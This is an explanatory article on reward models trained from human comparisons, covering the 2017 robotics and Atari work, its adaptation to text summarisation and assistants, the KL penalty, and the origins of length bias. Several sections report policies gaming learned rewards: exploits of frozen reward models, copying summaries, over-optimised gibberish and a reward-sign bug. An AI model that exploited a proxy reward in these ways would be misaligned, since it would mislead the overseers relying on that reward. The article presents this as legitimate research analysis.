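# Reward Models Learned from Human Comparisons of Text: Length Bias and Rater Disagreement

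## How a reward is learned from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that gives an output a single score. Human raters compare two outputs and pick one, and training adjusts the network until the outputs they pick score higher than the ones they reject. A second network, which produces the outputs, is then trained to get higher scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and is best known from chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a 2017 paper about simulated robots and Atari video games as the primary reference for RLHF, and dates the earliest work on language models to 2019. When RLHF is applied to text, reward models tend to score longer responses higher than their quality warrants, and raters often disagree about which output is better.

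Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a function that takes in what an agent observes and gives a probability to each action it could take next. For text, the policy is the language model that writes the responses. After each action the environment supplies a number, the reward, and training makes actions that lead to a larger total reward more likely. In an Atari game the points can serve as the reward, but many tasks have no points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. If an engineer writes a simple formula for success, the robot will often satisfy the formula without doing what the engineer wanted. Demonstrations help only where a person can do the task, which is hard with a many-jointed robot whose body is very different from a human's. Scoring everything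 by hand would require a person to watch hundreds or thousands of hours of trial and error.

Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of the behaviour, fitted a reward model to those judgments, and used the model to score the rest. Lambert points to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions, as a precedent. Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from earlier researchers who had asked people to compare whole runs, but they used short clips instead. This gave them about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

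### Three processes at once

The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the rewards that the reward model predicts. The policy never receives the true reward. Meanwhile, the system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recorded behaviour and sends them in twos to a rater, who picks the better one. The two clips and the rater's choice make up a preference pair. Later work on text uses two responses to the same prompt instead of clips. A third process refits the reward model to the choices collected so far.

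All of this runs asynchronously, so the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the action probabilities directly and had worked with changing rewards before. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and the labelling rate then fell as training went on. This schedule was meant to provide a usable reward model at the start and enough fresh labels later to cover behaviour that the early clips did not contain.

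The raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen", with a sentence or two on what counted as better in each task. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes. They could also click "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the system discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Raters took three to five seconds per answer on average.

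### From choices to scores

A rater's choice is a single bit, while the policy needs a number at every step. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians use to rank items from pairwise contests. It assumes that the probability of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Christiano and colleagues took the score of a clip to be the sum of the rewards predicted for its steps. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward that the model predicts for observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and $R_A$ for the sum of these over clip A. Then

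$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

To fit the network, the training process compares these probabilities with what raters chose, by means of the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison the loss is

$$-\left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right],$$

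where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are 1 and 0 if the rater chose A, 0 and 1 if the rater chose B, and one half each for a tie. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice that the rater made.

Suppose the predicted rewards in clip A add up to 1.2 and those in clip B to 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives A a probability of 0.69. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater picks B, it is 1.17. The update then changes the two sums, by more when the model had given the rater's choice a low probability. The label applies to the whole clip and doesn't show which moment led to the rater's choice. Over many comparisons, the predicted reward rises for steps that appear more often in preferred clips than in rejected ones.

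Raters make mistakes, and the plain formula handles them badly. When one clip is far better than the other, the formula gives the worse one almost no chance of being chosen, so a single misplaced click produces a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. In the example, this barely changes the probability, which goes from 0.69 to 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67. The effect is much larger when the clips are far apart. With a difference of 6 between the sums, a mistaken label produces a loss of 6.0 under the plain formula and 2.95 under the adjusted one, and the adjusted loss stays below 3.0 however large the difference grows. The adjustment treats error as a constant rate and does not account for two raters who both look carefully and want different things.

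### What the choices leave open

The formula contains only the difference $R_A - R_B$. Both clips in a pair have the same number of steps, so if the model adds 0.5 to the reward of every step in a pair of 25-step clips, both sums rise by 12.5 and the predicted choice doesn't change. Therefore, no number of comparisons can determine the right constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) states formally that the Bradley-Terry model identifies the reward up to an additive constant.

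Doubling the two sums in the example to 2.4 and 0.8 changes the prediction from 0.69 to 0.83, so the data help determine how large the scores should be. But that size depends on how consistently people choose. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that if the choice model includes a temperature, a number for how random the choices are, multiplying both the reward and the temperature by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. Christiano and colleagues' formula in effect sets the temperature to one, so a large gap between two scores can mean that people strongly prefer one clip, or only that they consistently chose it out of a mild preference.

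Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an unlimited supply of comparisons could determine. They found that noisy choices contain more information than perfect ones. If raters choose A over B 69% of the time, one can run the logistic formula in reverse and recover the gap of 0.8 between the two scores. A rater who never errs chooses A every time whether the gap is 0.8 or 8, so those choices reveal only which score is higher. The advantage holds only if the noise has the logistic form, and Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on that and on infinite data. Raters who err in some other way would still yield scores with definite-looking gaps, but those gaps would be wrong.

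Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the fitted scores, and Christiano and colleagues regarded the scale as arbitrary too. They therefore normalised the scores to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, which was 1 in the robotics tasks and 0.05 in Atari. They noted that for Atari they could have changed the learning rate instead, but rescaling let them keep the settings that worked for the real game reward. In the direct sequel, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues repeated the normalisation every 100,000 agent steps. They had found the value of 0.05 by trial, and warned that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of its rewards.

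### Do people add up rewards?

The formula assumes that a rater's preference depends on the total reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) disputes this and proposes that preference depends instead on regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. For example, in a game that gives points only at the goal, one clip might show the agent walking toward the goal and another show it walking away, with no points scored in either. The total reward is the same, so the rater should be indifferent, but nearly anyone would choose the first clip, which has lower regret.

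Raters in 2017 were told to judge only the events they saw in the clip, and to ignore how the agent had got there, so that their choices would fit the summed-reward reading. The results suggest that this worked only in part. People seem to reward what looks like the start of something good, and the formula then counts the start as good in itself. This helped in the driving game Enduro, where raters gave credit for any progress toward passing other cars. Random exploration seldom gets a car past another, so the agent that learned from the raters did better than one trained on the actual score with a similar algorithm. The same habit did harm in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. Their rater preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting reward model had "reward pits", places where the agent fell into repetitive and fruitless behaviour.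 In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than agents trained on labels computed from the game score.

### An ensemble, and which clips to ask about

The reward model in these experiments was an ensemble, by default of three networks. Christiano and colleagues trained each network on its own random resample of the labels, normalised each network's output separately, and used the average as the reward. Because a few thousand labels are few for a neural network, they also held out about 37% of the data for each network to check for overfitting. They adjusted the regularisation, which penalises large weights, to keep the loss on the held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

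The ensemble also chose which pairs of clips the rater compared. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each network predict which clip the rater would prefer, and sent the rater the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This assumes that the rater's answer adds little when the predictions already agree. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks the agent did worse than when the system picked pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues also saw no benefit, found that the method slowed the updates of the reward model, and went back to random pairs. Neither group gave a firm explanation. Part of the reason may be that predictions also vary on clips of nearly equal merit, where the rater's answer is close to random.

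### What the labels bought

The first test used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move to the right. Each has a known reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used only to measure the outcome. They also kept episodes from ending early, because an episode that stops when the robot falls reveals part of the task. With 700 labels from a human rater, the agent nearly matched one trained on the true reward. For comparison, they ran the same method with a synthetic oracle, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, a human label ranged from half as useful as an oracle's label to equally useful. On the ant task, human labels produced better results than the oracle's, apparently because the raters had instructions to prefer an upright robot.

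With 1,400 oracle labels, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward, even though the labels contain no information that the true reward lacks. According to Christiano and colleagues, this is likely because the learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually comes before success, so the policy has more feedback to learn from.

The seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each, were harder, and results varied widely. Agents trained on only 3,300 oracle labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. With oracle labels, agents approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout, though they improved a good deal. In most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer oracle labels. Human labels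 failed clearly on Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two from that game are hard to understand. These comparisons call for some caution because the human results come from a single run per task, while the others average three or five, and because one of the researchers was the rater on two of the robotics tasks.

The method was meant for goals such as a backflip, where nobody had a formula for the reward but anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. For these goals, the evidence consists of videos. The hopper learned to do backflips in a row, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a researcher's time. A simulated cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent in Enduro learned to keep level with the other cars from about 1,300.

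Human time was no longer the main obstacle. Raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage.

### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues then removed one component at a time, with the oracle supplying the labels, to find out which mattered. In the robotics tasks, a network trained to predict each clip's true total reward did much worse than one trained on comparisons, because the size of the rewards varies too much there to predict easily. In Atari, where the rewards had already been reduced to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. People also found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, which was the original reason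 for using comparisons.

In the robotics tasks, learning was far less efficient when raters compared single frames instead of clips. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip and less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a short clip, but for longer clips their rating time increased linearly with length. The researchers used the shortest clip length at which this linear relationship held.

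When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training, the method sometimes failed. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The early clips came from an unskilled policy, so they taught the reward model only part of the true reward. As the agent improved, it reached situations that no rater had judged, and it maximised the part of the reward that the model had learned. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be collected throughout training.

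Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In no game did the new agents do significantly better than the original ones, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Persistent exploits appeared only with frozen models. When raters kept labelling during training, they could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common.

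A well-trained agent is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is good. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested reward models by using them to train new agents from scratch. In a simulated cheetah task, letting the original agent practise longer between rounds of labelling made it better but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labelled clips had come to show mostly skilled running, so the reward model gave beginners little guidance. Ensembles helped in a small two-room grid world. With five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, while with a single network, almost as many did substantially worse than the original as did better. The original agents performed the same either way, so the usual test of checking only their performance would have missed the difference. These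 are toy settings with simple rewards, and McKinney and colleagues do not claim that the same remedies work at a larger scale.

They argue that if a method's reward cannot train a second agent, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward, and the reward model was a useful aid in learning that policy. Some recent work does not fit a reward model. *SP3O* (2026) still uses comparisons of short segments, but it estimates the difference in return between two segments from them and updates the policy using those estimates.

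## What changed when the outputs became text

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model receives a prompt, such as a question or an article to summarise, and writes a response. As a policy, it observes the prompt and the tokens so far, and its action is the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

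Researchers at two companies adapted the 2017 method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues moved from single tasks to whatever requests OpenAI's customers typed, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Christiano was an author of all three OpenAI papers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained a conversational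 assistant.

| Design choice | Clips, 2017 | Text, 2019 to 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raters give | Comparisons | Comparisons | Kept |
| Reward model and policy | Separate networks | Separate networks | Kept |
| Normalisation of scores | Zero mean, fixed standard deviation | Zero mean at OpenAI; fixed variance only in Ziegler and colleagues | Kept in part |
| Unit that gets a score | Each step, summed over a clip | The whole response | Changed |
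| Options per question | Two | Four in Ziegler and colleagues, two in Stiennon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues, four to nine in Ouyang and colleagues | Changed |
| Timing of labels | Throughout training | Mostly in batches; weekly rounds in Bai and colleagues | Changed |
| Ensemble | Average of three networks | One network | Dropped |
| Query selection | Pairs on which the ensemble varied most | No selection by uncertainty | Dropped |
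| Assumed error rate | 10% | None in OpenAI's loss formulas | Dropped |
| Language model as starting point for the reward model | No | Yes | Added |
| KL penalty | No | A charge for moving away from the starting model | Added |
| Ordinary text mixed into policy training | No | Yes, in Ouyang and colleagues | Added |

### Comparisons, separate networks and normalised scores

Ziegler and colleagues first asked raters to score samples from 1 to 10, which can give more information per label than a choice between samples. In practice, good raters often used the scale differently. Many scores fell on one or two values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The scores also drifted during training because raters adjusted to the new samples as the policy changed. The researchers switched to comparisons, which had been almost as useful as exact scores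 in their tests on synthetic tasks.

They also tried using one network as both reward model and policy, hoping that shared training would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation by the policy. This failed because they had at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model but two million responses for the policy. The network had to train on the human labels many times to keep performing well on them, so it overfitted.

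Normalising the reward scores became simpler. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original language model's responses. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted the scores, so that summaries written by the Reddit posters averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with responses written by their raters. Shifting the scores fixes their zero point, which comparisons cannot determine, but doesn't change the scale learned from the training data.

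### One score for a whole response

The reward model for text takes a prompt $x$ and a finished response $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that it uses the difference between two such numbers instead of the difference between two sums. The policy writes a response, receives its score, and the episode ends. OpenAI's three papers use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Because each response gets only one score, PPO has to infer from many scored responses which tokens helped.

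Raters comparing clips gave credit for promising starts. Scoring whole responses removes this difficulty for summaries, because a finished summary has no later part for a rater to anticipate. The difficulty can return in conversation, where a response may be valuable mainly for the later exchanges it leads to.

With text, the two options in a preference pair answer the same prompt, whereas two clips could come from different moments in a game. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt therefore leaves the predicted choices unchanged. It doesn't change the best policy either, because the policy chooses only among responses to the prompt it has received. In a game, adding a positive constant to the reward at every step can change the agent's behaviour, because it makes longer episodes worth more.

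### From pairs to rankings

Reading a Reddit post takes longer than watching a two-second clip. To get more from each reading, Ziegler and colleagues showed the rater four responses and asked for the best. They extended the formula to match, so that the probability of choosing response $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model. A choice among four shows that one response beats three others, but it leaves the order of those three unknown. Stiennon and colleagues went back to pairs, while Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. They trained the reward model on these pairs, and the loss for one prompt is

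$$L = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the network's score for response $i$, and the sum runs over every pair in which the rater ranked $i$ above $j$. Training lowers the average of $L$ over all prompts. Each pair's term is the 2017 cross-entropy loss for a comparison with a definite winner. The fraction in front averages over the pairs from one prompt. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

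Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Pairs from the same ranking are closely related. In a ranking of nine responses, each one appears in eight pairs, so the network could be updated on the same text eight separate times. The researchers then put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element, so that one update used them together. The model stopped overfitting and became more accurate on held-out comparisons. The change also saved computation, because the network reads each response once and reuses the score in every pair.

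Bai and colleagues built the comparison into a chat. At each turn the rater saw two responses, picked one, and continued the conversation from it, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. Raters picked the better response when the goal was helpfulness, but for harmlessness they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, so these conversations got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but concluded that it made training a model to be both helpful and harmless harder. They advised others to let conversations move in the better direction.

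### Labels in batches

Ziegler and colleagues compared two schedules for collecting labels. In the online version, raters kept labelling samples from the current policy, and the reward model was refitted 19 times after the first fit. In the offline version, all the labels were for samples from the original language model. The schedule made no difference on the style tasks, but raters preferred the online policy's summaries about two-thirds of the time. Ziegler and colleagues cautioned that training runs varied considerably and that a gap they saw on an automatic metric could be mostly noise.

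They still advised against fully online labelling. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training would break the whole run. By the time quality checks caught a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on that rater's answers. They proposed collecting a batch of labels, fitting the reward model, freezing it while training the policy against it, and then collecting another batch on the new policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues did this, refitting the reward model each time on all the labels collected so far. Most of the comparisons in Ouyang and colleagues' work used outputs from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

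Collecting labels in batches gives less protection against exploits than the fresh labels in the Atari experiments did. Bai and colleagues partly returned to fresh labels. For about five weeks, they had raters compare outputs from newly trained policies, collected 22,000 more helpfulness comparisons, and updated the reward model and the policy roughly weekly. Raters clearly preferred the resulting models. Because the raters had probably improved over the project, Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with the dataset size held fixed, which supported the conclusion that fresh comparisons improved the models.

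### The ensemble, query selection and the error rate

In all four papers a single reward model supplied the score. Stiennon and colleagues trained between three and ten copies with different random seeds, because the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer affected the results. They kept the copy that did best on held-out comparisons rather than combining the copies into an ensemble. Bai and colleagues used a second reward model as a check. They trained one model on each half of their data, optimised the policy against the first, and scored its responses with both. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors particular to the first.

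Query selection had produced poor results in games, so leaving it out probably did little harm. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned query selection only as an option for future work with batches. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time.

The loss formulas in OpenAI's three papers omit the assumed 10% error rate, so a mistaken label on two responses with very different scores produces the full logarithmic loss, which the 2017 adjustment had capped. The researchers tried instead to reduce errors during labelling. For Ziegler and colleagues, the labelling company Scale AI mixed in test questions on which trusted raters had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering the labels afterwards generally made the reward model less accurate, and that keeping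 even the labels raters had marked as low-confidence worked better than discarding them.

Bai and colleagues also did not use ties. They asked raters how strongly they preferred a response, discarded the comparisons at the weakest setting, and treated the rest alike, whether the preference was slight or overwhelming.

### Starting from a language model

A few thousand comparisons are too few to train a network to process language from scratch, so the researchers started from a language model that already predicted text well. They replaced its last layer, which turns the network's internal representation into next-token probabilities, with a randomly initialized layer that outputs a single score. Bai and colleagues also added a round of preference training before training the network on their human comparisons.

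Starting from GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 labels for each style task. Raters preferred the trained policy to the original GPT-2 on 88% of passages for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that such tasks need few labels because language models learn about sentiment from ordinary text. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8. But Ouyang and colleagues found that training reward models with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, and used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy.

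### The KL penalty

The policy also starts as a competent language model, and reinforcement learning can destroy that competence. Ziegler and colleagues took a remedy from earlier work on dialogue and subtracted a charge from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\rho$ is the language model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a response eight times as probable, the logarithm is 2.08. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value they used for news summaries, the response's reward falls by 0.21. A response that has become less probable gets a small increase in reward instead. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in units called nats. It is zero when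 the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

Ziegler and colleagues also give the policy that would maximise this combined reward:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, scoring 0.2 higher than another response multiplies a response's odds against it by $e^2$, or about 7.4, compared with the original model. Scores enter the formula only after being divided by $\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. How far the policy moves therefore depends on the scale of the scores, which in turn depends on how consistently raters choose.

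The penalty makes the policy less likely to settle on a few stock responses and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks it also helped define a good answer, because raters judged style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Ziegler and colleagues tested what happens without a penalty for drifting from the original language model, replacing the human reward with a classifier that estimates whether an Amazon review is positive. The policy soon gave nearly the same string whatever the prompt. One example was "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding an incentive for variety changed the words, but the output was still gibberish.

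The penalty keeps the text fluent but does little to control its content. A programming error reversed the reward in Ziegler and colleagues' system, while the training still held the policy close to natural language. Raters were instructed to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy learned to write fluent, explicit text in response to any prompt. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem after it finished.

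Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token, but their models' scores on public tests of reading comprehension and translation still fell. They therefore added a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary text from its original training data. This greatly reduced the declines and hardly changed how often raters preferred the models' outputs.

### Summarisers that copied

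Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarisation policy that raters liked but the researchers did not want. After training on 60,000 labels, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though it usually skipped greetings and other preamble. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. However, they slightly preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text to the policy's summaries.

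Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying policy was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. They argue that accuracy alone does not explain why raters liked copied text so much more than summaries written by people. They conclude that some raters were judging summaries mainly by whether the text was copied, which is quick to spot, and that the quality checks had missed this.

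Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with raters. They paid raters by the hour, explained their own choices during a training period, answered questions in a shared chat room, and monitored how often raters agreed with them. Raters had to write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might overlook. Some of the earlier reference summaries, such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", had been poor, so the researchers also filtered the Reddit data.

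The copying largely went away. Measured by shared word pairs, the larger policy's summaries overlapped with the post by 46%, against 49% for the model it started from. Better rating may not be the only reason, because Stiennon and colleagues also began reinforcement learning from a model that had already been trained to imitate human summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues tried that starting point with their own raters, whole-sentence copying was only 6% on Reddit and 30% on news.

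A later check also suggests that the 2019 raters were less careless than they seemed, at least on news. Stiennon and colleagues' better-trained raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. The researchers examined 20 cases of strong preference and judged the raters' choices reasonable. The reference summary left out a key point in 13 of these cases and contained information that was not in the article in 10. On Reddit, simple copying did poorly with the new raters, so the suspicion of a shortcut is stronger there, though copying was also compared with better reference summaries, which had been filtered.

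### Better summaries, then worse ones

In Stiennon and colleagues' main result, raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human comparisons to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better than both, and raters still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

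Raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have them spend as many hours writing example summaries, so the experiment does not show whether comparing is a better use of a rater's time than writing.

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* also reports a test of how far a policy can be trained against a fixed reward model. Using an earlier version of their reward model, the researchers trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked raters to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the predicted preference continued to rise while raters' actual preference fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

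One policy had moved about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 to 18 for the policies used for the main result. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its other summaries repeated the same odd phrases and often ended with a plea for help. They conveyed the gist of the post, whereas training with no penalty produced gibberish.

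The pleas may reflect a flaw that Stiennon and colleagues found when testing their reward models. They added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time. More than half of the training posts came from a relationship forum, where such a question is often a fair summary of what the writer wants.

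Distance from the starting model is only a rough guide to this kind of damage. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Raters found its summaries about as good as PPO's at the same average reward, although PPO had moved much further from the starting model in KL divergence. Quality also eventually declined when the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, a formula that counts word overlap with a reference summary, and it peaked earlier and at a lower level than with the learned reward.

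Bai and colleagues found their reward model's probabilities well calibrated on helpfulness. When the model gave a response an 80% probability of being chosen, raters chose it about 80% of the time. This calibration held for responses like those in the training data but failed as policies reached much higher scores. The model was also less accurate at predicting raters' choices when both responses in a pair already scored well. This was one reason for weekly labelling, since the reward model needs examples of good responses to tell them apart.

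### Human comparisons beside other feedback

Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Factual accuracy is a poor fit for this. Their raters did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that did not work. In one test, the reward model scored a fluent account of American presidential elections with subtle errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues thought that methods independent of human feedback might work better for honesty, since many sources of truth do not depend on human judgment.

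*Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human feedback on harmlessness with feedback from an AI system. Human comparisons still trained the initial assistant to be helpful, so the assistant could pick up habits that raters rewarded without meaning to. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Without a rater, a program can check whether code passes a test or a sum is correct. No such test covers everything a reader wants from a summary or a piece of advice. Raters can use a written rubric to score qualities separately, but someone must still decide how much each quality should count. Stiennon and colleagues already gave raters a rubric with separate scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence, though they used it to evaluate summaries and trained on overall comparisons.

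## How length entered the reward

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher than their quality warrants. Researchers also use the term for the same tendency in judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two responses. The bias had little chance to develop in the early experiments because raters compared clips of equal length and, later, texts of similar length.

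### Equal clips and capped summaries

Christiano and colleagues gave both clips in a pair the same number of steps, 25 in Atari and 15 to 60 in the robotics tasks. Raters could not choose a clip for being longer, so the reward model could not learn to favour length from their choices. The researchers also removed variable-length episodes so that early endings would not reveal the task. When a robot fell, the agent received a penalty and the episode continued. In Atari, the agent got no signal when it lost a life or the game restarted, so its play was effectively one continuous episode.

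Later research on control tasks still assumes clips of equal length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption and shows what can go wrong when a task can end early or late. Comparing clips of equal length cannot determine the constant in the reward per step, yet that constant affects whether the agent gets more reward by ending the task or continuing. If the predicted rewards along some loop back to the same place add up to more than zero, the agent gets the most reward by circling forever. If the rewards along every loop add up to less than zero, it gets the most by finishing, even when finishing is the wrong thing to do.

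Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared an agent that maximised the learned rewards over time with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the loop totals correctly predicted which did better. Including clips that continue past the end of the task at zero reward reduced the problem but did not remove it. Knox and colleagues suggest that poor results in tasks of varying length may partly explain why researchers often force every episode to the same length.

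A reward model for text avoids this problem because it scores the whole response at once. If the score were instead a sum over tokens, adding a constant $c$ to every token's score would change the gap between two responses of $n_A$ and $n_B$ tokens by $c(n_A - n_B)$, which is zero only if the lengths are equal. Raters' choices between responses of different lengths would therefore determine how much an extra token adds to the score. If raters tended to choose longer responses, the fitted value would be positive.

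In the first experiments on text, summaries differed only a little in length. Ziegler and colleagues let the policy write summaries of up to 75 tokens. For the summaries shown to raters, they sampled until they got a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and cut the text there. The longest summary a rater saw was therefore at most about a third longer than the shortest. During reinforcement learning, a summary without such a line break received a score of −1 whatever its content, which was one standard deviation below average on their normalised scale.

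For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues cut each continuation at a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. They called this a crude approximation to the end of a sentence and used it to make the raters' task a little easier. They did not present this rule as a safeguard against a preference for length.

Stiennon and colleagues limited length for that reason. They kept only Reddit posts whose own summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, and defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. The filter applied to the summaries that the models learned to imitate and that raters used as a reference, but not to the posts used in reinforcement learning, where the policy needs no reference summary.

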